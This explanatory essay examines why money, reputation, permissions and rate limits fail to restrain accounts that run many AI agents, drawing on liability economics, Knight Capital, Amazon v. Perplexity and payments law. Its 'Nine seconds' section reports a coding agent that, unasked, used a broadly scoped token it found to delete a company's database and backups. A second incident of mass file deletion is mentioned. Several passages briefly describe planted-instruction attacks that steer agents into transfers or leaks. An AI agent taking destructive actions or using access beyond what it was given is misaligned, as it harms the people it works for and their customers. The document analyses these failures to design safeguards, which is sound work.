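Economists call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay all they owe for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this affects behavior. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, since they lose everything either way. They may therefore take up overly risky activities and take too little care in them.

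In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care someone takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident with that much care, L is the loss if one happens, and y is the person's assets, which are smaller than L. The best amount of care for everyone together minimizes

x + p(x) × L

But if the law makes people pay for every accident they cause, someone who cares only about the average outcome minimizes

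x + p(x) × y

Suppose checking the agents' work costs the caterer $4,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The checks prevent $5,000 of harm on average, so they are worth making. But a caterer with $30,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the checks save the caterer only $1,500 on average, and the caterer skips them. They start to pay for themselves when the caterer has $80,000 in assets.

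Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they were careless. Taking proper care then removes the whole liability instead of halving its probability, so the checks are worthwhile for a caterer with at least $40,000, though one with $30,000 still wouldn't make them.

The same reasoning suggests that people with few assets may run too many agents. Suppose each agent earns the caterer $500 a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 accident, which the caterer must pay for even if it wasn't careless. An agent does $1,000 of harm a year on average, so it would be better to run none. But the caterer has only $30,000 to lose, so one agent costs it $300 a year on average and leaves a $200 profit.

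With fifty agents, the average harm is $50,000 a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39.5%, so the caterer loses about $11,850 on average and earns $25,000. The average cost per agent has fallen from $300 to $237, because the caterer can lose the same $30,000 only once. In this case, a small balance makes each further agent cheaper to run and so doesn't restrain the account.

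Insurance could cover the rest of the harm, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the caterer bought full coverage for $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that other people would otherwise bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Either requirement can improve people's decisions, but it also keeps some people with little money out of the activity. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful only if the insurer can see how much care they take. An insurer could ask how many agents a customer runs, but would find it harder to tell how well the customer checks them.

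### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

A firm with a lot of capital can also come close to ruin before any person or system checks its orders against that capital. The best-documented example, which predates today's AI agents, is Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account below comes from an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

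Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, also sent child orders, and a counter stopped it once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

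In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and none did.

When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. For each of the 212 parent orders it received, the server kept sending child orders even after it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. These orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

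The staff had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

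### Why the firm's capital didn't stop the orders

Knight did have a position limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the trades would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's final positions came to more than 3,300 times the limit.

The firm relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades had happened. The screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also sent no automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

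US law already required something better. The Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance, counting all of that party's orders together;
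- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, either one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- restrict the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has approved;
- send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff who monitor them.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule also covers customers who trade directly under the broker's identifier. Its threshold applies to each customer's combined orders, so fifty agents on one customer's account should share a single threshold.

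The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule by failing to link capital thresholds to its orders and by having too few controls in the router. A control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it might have caught the fault almost at once. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the agency brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

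Knight's losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes, but its capital didn't limit the orders it could send. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half the trading. Its orders gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and gave others better ones.

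The Market Access Rule in effect puts the argument about money into practice. Capital restrains an account in time only if software checks each order against that capital before the order leaves. Knight's fault lay in one old program. An AI agent might have noticed that it had already bought enough, but fifty agents can also follow the same bad instruction.

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA says some brokers still set unreasonable capital and credit limits, and some haven't documented why their limits are reasonable (FindKnowDo, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*). The report also suggests that AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can use (Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its view of trading by agents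 on retail platforms (Jarvis, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, 2026).

### Acts without a price

An account holder's money can't limit what an agent does for free. If sending messages costs nothing, someone with an empty bank account can send as many as a millionaire. GitHub's published limits would let either of them post 12,000 comments a day.

The burden of such acts falls on the people who have to read or answer them, not on the account holder. Zhang and Xu similarly argue that the company that supplies an agent doesn't bear all the consequences of the agent's actions, and that some of the risks fall on the platform, other users and the people the agent deals with. NIH and arXiv turned to caps on submissions for the same reason. Their applicants and authors hadn't run out of any resource that would have limited how much they submitted.

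Reputation ought to restrain people here, because people who send junk lose others' trust. But a sender's reputation usually falls only after somebody has read the work, found it bad and told others.

acts before reputation falls = agents × acts per agent per week × weeks until others find out

Suppose a translator with ten years of good reviews completes three jobs a week by hand. She then lets twenty agents take three jobs a week each, and their translations are poor. If clients take two weeks to find the errors and post reviews, the agents will have delivered 120 bad translations by the time the first review appears, compared with six if she had started to do poor work by hand.

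Those 120 clients hired her because of her reputation, so in this case her reputation made the harm possible. She can also lose her good name only once, so the last hundred bad translations hurt her little more than the first twenty, just as the caterer could lose the same $30,000 only once. Reputation is an even weaker limit on someone with a new account, who has hardly any to lose.

### Nine seconds

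Permissions can fail as a limit too, because an account holder often has the right to do something disastrous. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Customers lost reservations, and some rental firms couldn't find the records of people arriving to pick up cars.

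Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a database was a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to delete one. It found a Railway token stored on the user's computer and used it to send the request. The token was valid for everything in the account, so Railway's API carried out the deletion as it would have for any ordinary script.

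Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but its setup process didn't make clear which kind to choose. People who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, while the API deleted it immediately. After the incident, Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

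PocketOS's money and standing could not have prevented this, and neither could a rate limit, because the damage took only a single request. The remedy was to delay the effect, which again gives the holder time to intervene. A rate limit would help more when the damage takes many steps. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes Claude Code allegedly deleting a developer's files at more than 450 a second. With a limit of one deletion a second, the developer would have lost about 100 files in that time.

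The mistake at PocketOS involved only one agent, but running more agents makes such a mistake more likely. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of doing something this destructive on any working day. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year of 250 working days is about 22% with one agent and over 99% with twenty.

### What other people can check

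Defenders of the argument can reply that an account holder can't do most important things alone, which is a good answer to much of this. A lender checks the borrower's credit, a supplier asks whether the buyer has authority to sign, and a company requires a director's approval for large purchases. If one person sends 500 letters, the recipient will soon stop taking them seriously.

Credit and authority checks block many requests. No bank will lend a student $1 million just because fifty agents applied. But each check usually covers one request and relies on what the records show at that moment. If twenty agents apply to twenty lenders for $5,000 each within a few minutes, every lender may see a customer with no other loans, and the customer could end up owing $100,000. A person filling in forms by hand would take days, so later lenders would be more likely to see the earlier loans.

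Checks also depend on someone following up on warnings. On November 5, 2026, FINRA fined a brokerage firm $4.2 million, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). One of the firm's accounts set off almost 13,000 alerts for possible market manipulation over about 18 months, or roughly 24 a day. FINRA alleges that the firm failed to investigate these alerts in time and that it approved more than 120,000 accounts without good reason to believe it knew who the customers were. Over 50 customers had sent a photo of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case doesn't concern AI agents, but it shows that checks can fail when activity grows faster than the staff who handle it.

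Separate approval works well for rare and important acts, such as signing a lease. Robinhood turns on approvals by default for trades by its own agents, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. But approving 200 trades a day at half a minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the customer may start to approve them out of habit, as people do with login requests. Agents can also keep each order below an approval threshold, as they can with a cap per purchase, unless the company adds up their orders.

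The reply is most convincing about opinions. If one account posts the same view 500 times, most readers will treat it as one person's view, because the shared account makes the single source easy to see. Discounting works less well when each message needs its own answer. If a resident's agents report 300 real potholes, the city has 300 repairs to make and can't reasonably count them as one. Somebody also has to read at least part of a flood of messages to judge whether it is worth reading.

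So the reply is strongest when another person has to agree before anything happens and can see the account's other commitments. It is much weaker when a computer carries out each valid request automatically or an office has to respond to everyone who writes.

The table lists the limits that an account with many agents is likely to reach first. For spending, the first limit is the holder's own money. The same is true for trading only if the broker checks each order in advance.

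| Kind of influence | What binds first | What more agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The balance, credit line or total cap | The holder reaches the same maximum sooner and has less time to notice mistakes |
| Contracts | The other side's checks on credit and authority | The holder can promise more than they can deliver if each check covers only one contract |
| Trading | The broker's capital or margin check, if it comes before the order | The same money supports far more trades, and a late check allows losses beyond the balance |
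| Speech | The platform's posting limit, then readers' patience | Posts multiply, but each gets less attention |
| Administrative requests | The office's capacity to answer, or its cap per person | The holder takes a larger share of the queue |
| Control of data | The token's permissions and any delay before deletion | A destructive mistake becomes more likely, however much money the holder has |

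## Who answers for the agents, and may a service refuse them?

Booking a restaurant table usually costs nothing, so neither money nor reputation stops one diner from reserving tables at thirty restaurants for the same Saturday evening. Few people would bother to do this by hand, but agents could do it in a minute, and the diner could choose one restaurant at six o'clock and cancel the rest. Each restaurant would have received only one booking, which its rules allow. But if a table brings in $120 and none of the canceled tables are rebooked, the other 29 restaurants lose $3,480 between them.

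The diner was entitled to make any one of those bookings. Was the diner also entitled to have software make all thirty? The answer affects when a service may turn agents away and who should pay for the damage they do.

### Borrowed rights

Pattison and colleagues argue that services should normally let people use agents for anything they may do themselves, because an agent only exercises its principal's rights. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient's authority. They also compare an agent to a web browser, which customers choose for themselves.

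Companies often forbid customers to lend an account to a friend, and one could argue that they may forbid lending it to an agent too. Pattison and colleagues reply that the cases differ because the friend gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, while an agent would never have been a customer. But this distinction doesn't help a publisher whose flat price assumes that each subscriber reads a few articles a day. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that agents answering a single query may cause twenty times as much traffic as a person.

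The argument also has conditions. The agent must stay within what the user authorized and keep to limits that would bind the user too.

### When volume does the harm

Written limits are easy to apply to agents. If a theater sells four tickets per customer, a customer's twenty agents may buy four in total. A person's lack of time also limits what they can do, but it isn't a rule that anyone can break. If agents have to obey only the written rules, the diner may book all thirty tables. If they may do no more than the diner could have done by hand, they lose much of their value, since most people use agents to get more done.

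Pattison and colleagues write that agents can be confined to tasks their principal would be "able and entitled to perform." The diner is able and entitled to make each booking, but their argument is about who may perform an act, not how often. The restaurants would have the same complaint if the diner had asked thirty cousins to call them. So the argument works against a service that refuses agents just because they are software, but it gives no reason to reject a limit on quantity that applies to everyone.

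In the US, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 already prohibits people from getting around the technical measures that event ticket sellers use to enforce posted purchase limits. A buyer who does so can't use the fact that each ticket was for sale as a defense.

Pattison and colleagues would allow a restriction that meets three tests: it must serve its stated aim, it must be the mildest that would work, and it must not do more harm than good. A booking site's cap of three tables per customer per evening would probably pass. A ban on agents would fail the second test, because the cap would solve the problem. But the cap works only if one site handles most of the bookings. If the agents use thirty separate websites, no restaurant can see the other 29 bookings, and each may have to ask for a deposit.

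### What a platform's veto protects

Zhang and Xu take the risks to platforms more seriously. Automated use can overload a service, make fraud harder to detect and expose other people's data. A platform that may refuse any agent can protect itself against all three, and it has more reason to invest in security.

However, a platform can also use this power to demand a share of what others have built, which economists call *hold-up*. Suppose a company could create $100 of value by spending $60 to adapt its agent to an online store. If the store can block the agent afterward, it can demand half of that value in exchange for access. The company would spend $60 to get $50, so it doesn't adapt the agent.

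An unconditional right to use agents would remove the hold-up, but the company might then ignore harm to the store and its other customers. Suppose the harm comes to $70, and $20 of safety work would prevent it.

| Who decides whether the agent gets in | Company spends | Harm to others | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The store | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The customer | $60 | $70 | −$30 |
| The customer, if the agent meets a safety standard | $80 | $0 | $20 |

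Zhang and Xu favor the last arrangement, which they call *certified delegation*. A platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. To qualify, the agent would have to show that the user authorized it, keep records that others can check, and obey rate limits, among other things.

The best arrangement depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were only $10, an unconditional right would produce a net gain of $30, and the safety work would cost more than it saved. Zhang and Xu likewise find that no arrangement is best in every case. Their simulations use chosen values to illustrate the model and don't estimate effects in any real dispute. One customer's twenty agents will usually cause more congestion than one agent, so the case for conditions gets stronger as the number of agents grows.

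### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case is about an agent that shops in customers' logged-in Amazon accounts. The agent is an assistant built into Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next, and that the customer's own browser then contacts Amazon.

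Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued on November 4, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

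The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that it made no difference that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon may well have had both motives. Pattison and colleagues would accept security as a reason to restrict agents, but probably not advertising revenue.

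The courts have gone back and forth:

- On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from Amazon. Search Engine Journal explains that she treated the customer's consent and Amazon's permission as separate requirements.
- On March 17, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).
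- On August 4, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction.
- On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The August ruling depended on the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person." On the facts before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly, so the customer accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an AI browser.

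A different comparison could have led to a different result. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

The case is now back before the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Amazon is probably disputing the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by December 1 the district judge had cut part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court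 has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

### What a service can still do

Neither appeal ruling requires Amazon to let agents in. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, shortly before filing the new complaint. Muse's users now see a popup about unauthorized agents. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta says Muse can't see the passwords. For now, a US service may generally refuse any agent it can detect.

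A service can also enforce its terms against its own customers. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users. If it is the customer who accesses the site, then a customer with twenty agents has presumably made all of the agents' requests. The service may not need to sue, because it can close the account. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access.

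The ruling may also protect someone who runs agents on a laptop better than someone whose agents run in a data center. Ropes & Gray warns that courts could decide differently if a company's own servers contact the website, as they do with ChatGPT's cloud browser. A software trade association complained that the decision leaves "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

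Goldman compares the case with a 2007 dispute about volume, in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A company that helps customers evade purchase limits may therefore face more legal risk than one that supplies only a browser.

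Services can also sue for *trespass to chattels* (interference with someone else's movable property), but they have to show harm. In 2000, a federal court stopped a company whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against Ken Hamidi, a former employee who had emailed tens of thousands of its staff, because he hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. The court refused to count the time employees spent reading his messages as harm. So this doctrine can protect servers from agents, but it does little for the volunteers who have to read what agents send.

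Congress could change the rules, and Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. Pattison and colleagues want laws that make platforms disclose how they treat agents and make agents identify themselves. They suggest that, until such laws pass, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a platform that promises full access but secretly slows agents down, since that may deceive paying customers.

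### Who is bound by an agent's contract?

Suppose twenty agents act on the same instruction, and each orders a $300 printer. The principal has probably bought twenty printers for $6,000. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14 of the act, programs can form a contract with each other even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms.

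Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. If a customer types 100 instead of 10, and the shop's software offers no chance to correct it, the customer can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the goods unused. But the section covers errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's software, so it fits poorly if the customer's own agent types 100. And if the shop displayed a confirmation page, the agent had a chance to correct the order.

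The principal would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous. When only one side was mistaken, courts usually require more than the mistake itself, such as proof that the other side had reason to know of it. Twenty identical orders from one account within a minute might be enough, but it is unclear whether a shop has "reason to know" if only its software processed the orders.

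When a human employee makes a deal, courts look at the employee's authority. *Actual authority* covers what the employee reasonably believes the employer wants, based on what the employer has communicated. *Apparent authority* covers what the other side reasonably believes the employee may do, based on the employer's words or conduct. If a company has let an employee order laptops for years and then privately tells him not to spend more than $10,000 on an order, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can probably hold the company to a $40,000 order.

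These rules apply to software only by analogy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, describes programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unforeseen ways. A principal therefore can't easily escape a contract by showing that the agent ignored a private limit. But if the seller can see the limit, such as when an agent presents a signed mandate for $500, the seller can hardly claim to have believed that the principal agreed to a $900 order. Twenty valid mandates for $500 each, however, would not warn the seller that the principal hadn't agreed to the total.

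Courts have not settled how far to treat an AI agent as a simple tool. UETA's official comments anticipated programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law to them. A principal who gave careful instructions may argue that the company behind the model should share the loss. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for harm outside a contract). The company's liability matters most when the principal cannot pay a judgment, because the injured party may otherwise recover little.

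### Who pays for a transfer the customer didn't want?

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits the customer's loss from unauthorized transfers to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft. A customer who reports it later can lose up to $500, or more if they also fail to report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows them.

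These limits don't apply if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made the transfer. If a customer lends a roommate her debit card to buy $200 of groceries and he spends $1,400, she bears the whole $1,400. The bank becomes responsible for his transfers only after she tells it that he may no longer make them.

Suppose an agent with her card details spends $1,400 instead of $200. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent is like the roommate, she gave that company access. She probably pays either way. She could tell the bank to refuse further transfers, but if twenty agents use the same card number, the bank can't easily stop one without stopping them all.

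The outcome is much less certain when an agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. The customer could argue that the attacker made the transfer without her authority. The bank could reply that she gave the agent access and that the attacker never had her card details. Regulation E protects customers when a thief obtains a card or code by fraud, which supports her argument, but its drafters weren't thinking of fraud against a customer's software.

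A separate rule limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a customer who enters a card number in an agent's settings has probably given the agent some authority.

### Licensed delegates in the EU

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss from a stolen card or code, unless they acted fraudulently, were grossly negligent, or deliberately broke their duty to keep codes safe. A bank could argue that a customer who gives an agent their password has broken that duty.

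But the directive gives customers a limited right to delegate. They may let a licensed company start payments from their online accounts, and the bank may deny that company access only if the bank has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access. The company must identify itself to the bank and carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. If a payment through the company was unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the company if the company was responsible.

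By law, a licensed company that collects account information may use unattended software to retrieve it only four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the customer agree to more. The limit doesn't apply when the customer is actively asking for the information.

This system resembles Zhang and Xu's certified delegation, and it makes someone who can pay responsible for the delegate's mistakes. An AI agent that types the customer's password into a bank's website comes with none of these protections if its supplier has no license. The EU hasn't yet adopted the directive's replacement, and most of it probably won't apply before late 2028, so until then EU banks will have to handle agents' payments under rules written before such agents existed.

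## How can limits be rebuilt for accounts that many agents use?

A service that identifies only the account can't slow down or block a single agent, or trace which of twenty agents opened a payroll file. Many proposals therefore start by giving each agent its own identity. The agent signs in with a credential that names both the agent and its principal, and the logs record both.

The principal can then stop one agent without stopping the others. South also suggests credentials that expire after a set number of uses. If an agent goes wrong and the revocation of its access takes ten minutes to reach every service, a credential good for 50 operations still limits the agent to 50 operations.

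Separate identities also allow a baseline of normal use for each agent. Suppose twenty agents make 500 requests a day each, and an attacker gets one of them to make 300 more. The account's total rises by only 3%, which is easy to miss, but that agent's total rises by 60%.

### Microsoft's baselines for agents

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection already builds such baselines. It flags an agent that opens resources it doesn't normally use, signs in much more often than usual, or tries to reach something it has no permission for. It also flags an agent that signs in for a user whose own account looks compromised. Administrators can set a policy that blocks high-risk agents.

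All of these detections still run offline, so Microsoft calculates the risk after the agent has signed in. Microsoft says offline results can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with five to ten minutes for real-time checks. An agent that makes four requests a minute could make 11,520 in 48 hours. The detections can help a company find a compromised agent and then block it, but they act too late to limit how fast it makes requests.

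Microsoft's tools for detecting unusual agent behavior cover only agents that use its Entra Agent ID platform, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. Its documentation gives no accuracy or false-alarm rates. A company that triples a legitimate agent's workload could easily cause a sign-in spike, and an agent that exists for only ten minutes doesn't run long enough to establish a baseline.

### Permission to act, without a limit on how often

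*Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li of Huawei (2026), describes a way to decide which documents each agent may open. A chain of delegation must lead from the agent back to a person who may open the document, and the agent must have an active session in the part of the organization that the document belongs to.

In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives a second agent permission to read a design document. If the document contains a planted instruction to publish the company's code, the second agent can't follow it, because nobody gave it access to the code.

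Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no agent gets access without such a chain. In their largest test on synthetic data, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. They didn't test the system with real agents or in a working company.

Their rules determine whether an agent may open a document but don't limit how many it may open. Twenty agents with valid delegation chains from Alice could simultaneously read everything she can.

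Budgets attached to credentials don't necessarily solve this, because somebody still has to keep a running total, as with payment mandates. The token check in *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, leaves that to the software that runs the agents. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, also subtracts a sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget, so an agent can't get more money by creating sub-agents.

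Agents that share a budget can still get more than it allows if the person they act for can open another one. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how much data agents can obtain, where a second, separately approved grant for the same person doubles the capacity. To limit what one person's agents can do in total, a service therefore has to keep a count for that person.

### Two buckets for every action

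A two-level limit keeps one token bucket for each agent and another for the whole account. Each action has to pass both:

1. The agent sends a request with a credential that names the agent and its principal.
2. The service checks whether the agent's bucket and the account's bucket both hold enough tokens.
3. If both do, it subtracts the cost from both in one indivisible step, as with payment reservations, and accepts the request.
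4. If either doesn't, it subtracts nothing, rejects the request and reports which limit the agent has reached.

GitLab and Buildkite already do something similar with users and organizations. Agents would add another level below the user.

Suppose ten agents share an account and each may take 100 actions an hour. Limiting the whole account to 400 actions an hour stops the agents from taking 1,000, but if they use all 400, the person can't do anything on the account until the limit resets.

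The service can prevent this by adding a third count, for all the agents' actions combined, and capping it at 320. The person's own actions count only toward the limit of 400, so the agents always leave at least 80 for the person. If the agents are idle, the person can use all 400.

| Agents, all working at full speed | Actions with only a limit per agent | Actions with the shared limits | Left for the person |
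|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 320 | 80 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 320 | 80 |

The fourth agent adds only 20 actions, and further agents add none. The reserve also has to suit how people use the site. On GitLab, where one merge request page can take about 30 requests, a reserve of 80 requests would cover only two pages.

The agents can still crowd each other out. If three of the ten each use their full 100 actions, only 20 of the account's 320 are left for the other seven. The service could instead guarantee each agent 20 actions and let them compete for the remaining 120. The three fast agents would then get 180, and the other seven would keep 140. But any guaranteed actions an agent doesn't use are wasted unless the service lends them to the others.

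### What happened in a simulation

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides the most relevant test of a shared limit, a simulation of a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once.

With only per-agent limits, every purchase was allowed, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. Ten agents together stayed within the company's limit, but a thousand exceeded it 48-fold. When the system also checked a shared budget before each purchase, the company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs, even with more agents.

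The shared budget also let through only 14% of the purchases that agents attempted during the rush, and later purchases had to wait until it refilled. When one group of agents misbehaved, other groups completed only 48% of their work. Limiting each group to 60% of the budget raised that to 89%, which suggests that reserving part of the budget for the person would help too.

Mohammadi also found evidence that agents tend to act alike. In runs from a public test of planted instructions, the same instruction led to the same outside action 84% of the time on average, even though the agents had different tasks. If twenty agents on one account read the same misleading web page, most of them may make the same mistake, so limiting each agent separately protects the account much less than it seems to.

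All of these budget results come from a simulation with chosen values. No published study has measured how a two-level limit affects real customers whose agents share an account.

Enforcing the limit across many computers would also be harder than in this simulation. Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that agents can overspend a properly divided budget if replies get lost or messages repeat. Their system of reservations kept spending within the budget in all the failures they tested.

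### Charging more for what can't be undone

With a limit of 400 actions, an agent can read 400 pages or permanently delete 400 files. GitHub's points go a little way toward fixing this, since a change usually costs more than a read. A service could go further and charge each action according to the harm it might do:

| Action | Charge in points | How many 400 points allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read a page | 0.1 | 4,000 |
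| Edit a document that can be restored | 1 | 400 |
| Send a message to someone outside | 10 | 40 |
| Delete something permanently | Needs approval | None without approval |

The charges in the table are illustrative. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which develops a way to insure agents, gives a more detailed scale of how hard each action is to undo. Reading gets 0, editing a file with a saved history 0.1, deleting something that can be restored 0.7, sending an email 0.8, making a payment 0.9 and deleting permanently 1. A service that used only this scale would charge the same for a $5 payment as for a $5,000 one, so it would also need to consider the size of the effect.

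Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, would also charge more for repeated requests. Their multiplier is

h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age/T)

The sum covers all earlier requests for extra permission by the owner's related agents, including refused ones. Age is the time since each request, λ sets how much a repeat adds, and T is how long that effect takes to halve. With λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, four requests in quick succession make the next one use twice the usual amount of the budget. After half an hour without requests, it uses 1.5 times the usual amount. The agents can't avoid the increase by spreading requests among themselves, because they share one history and one budget.

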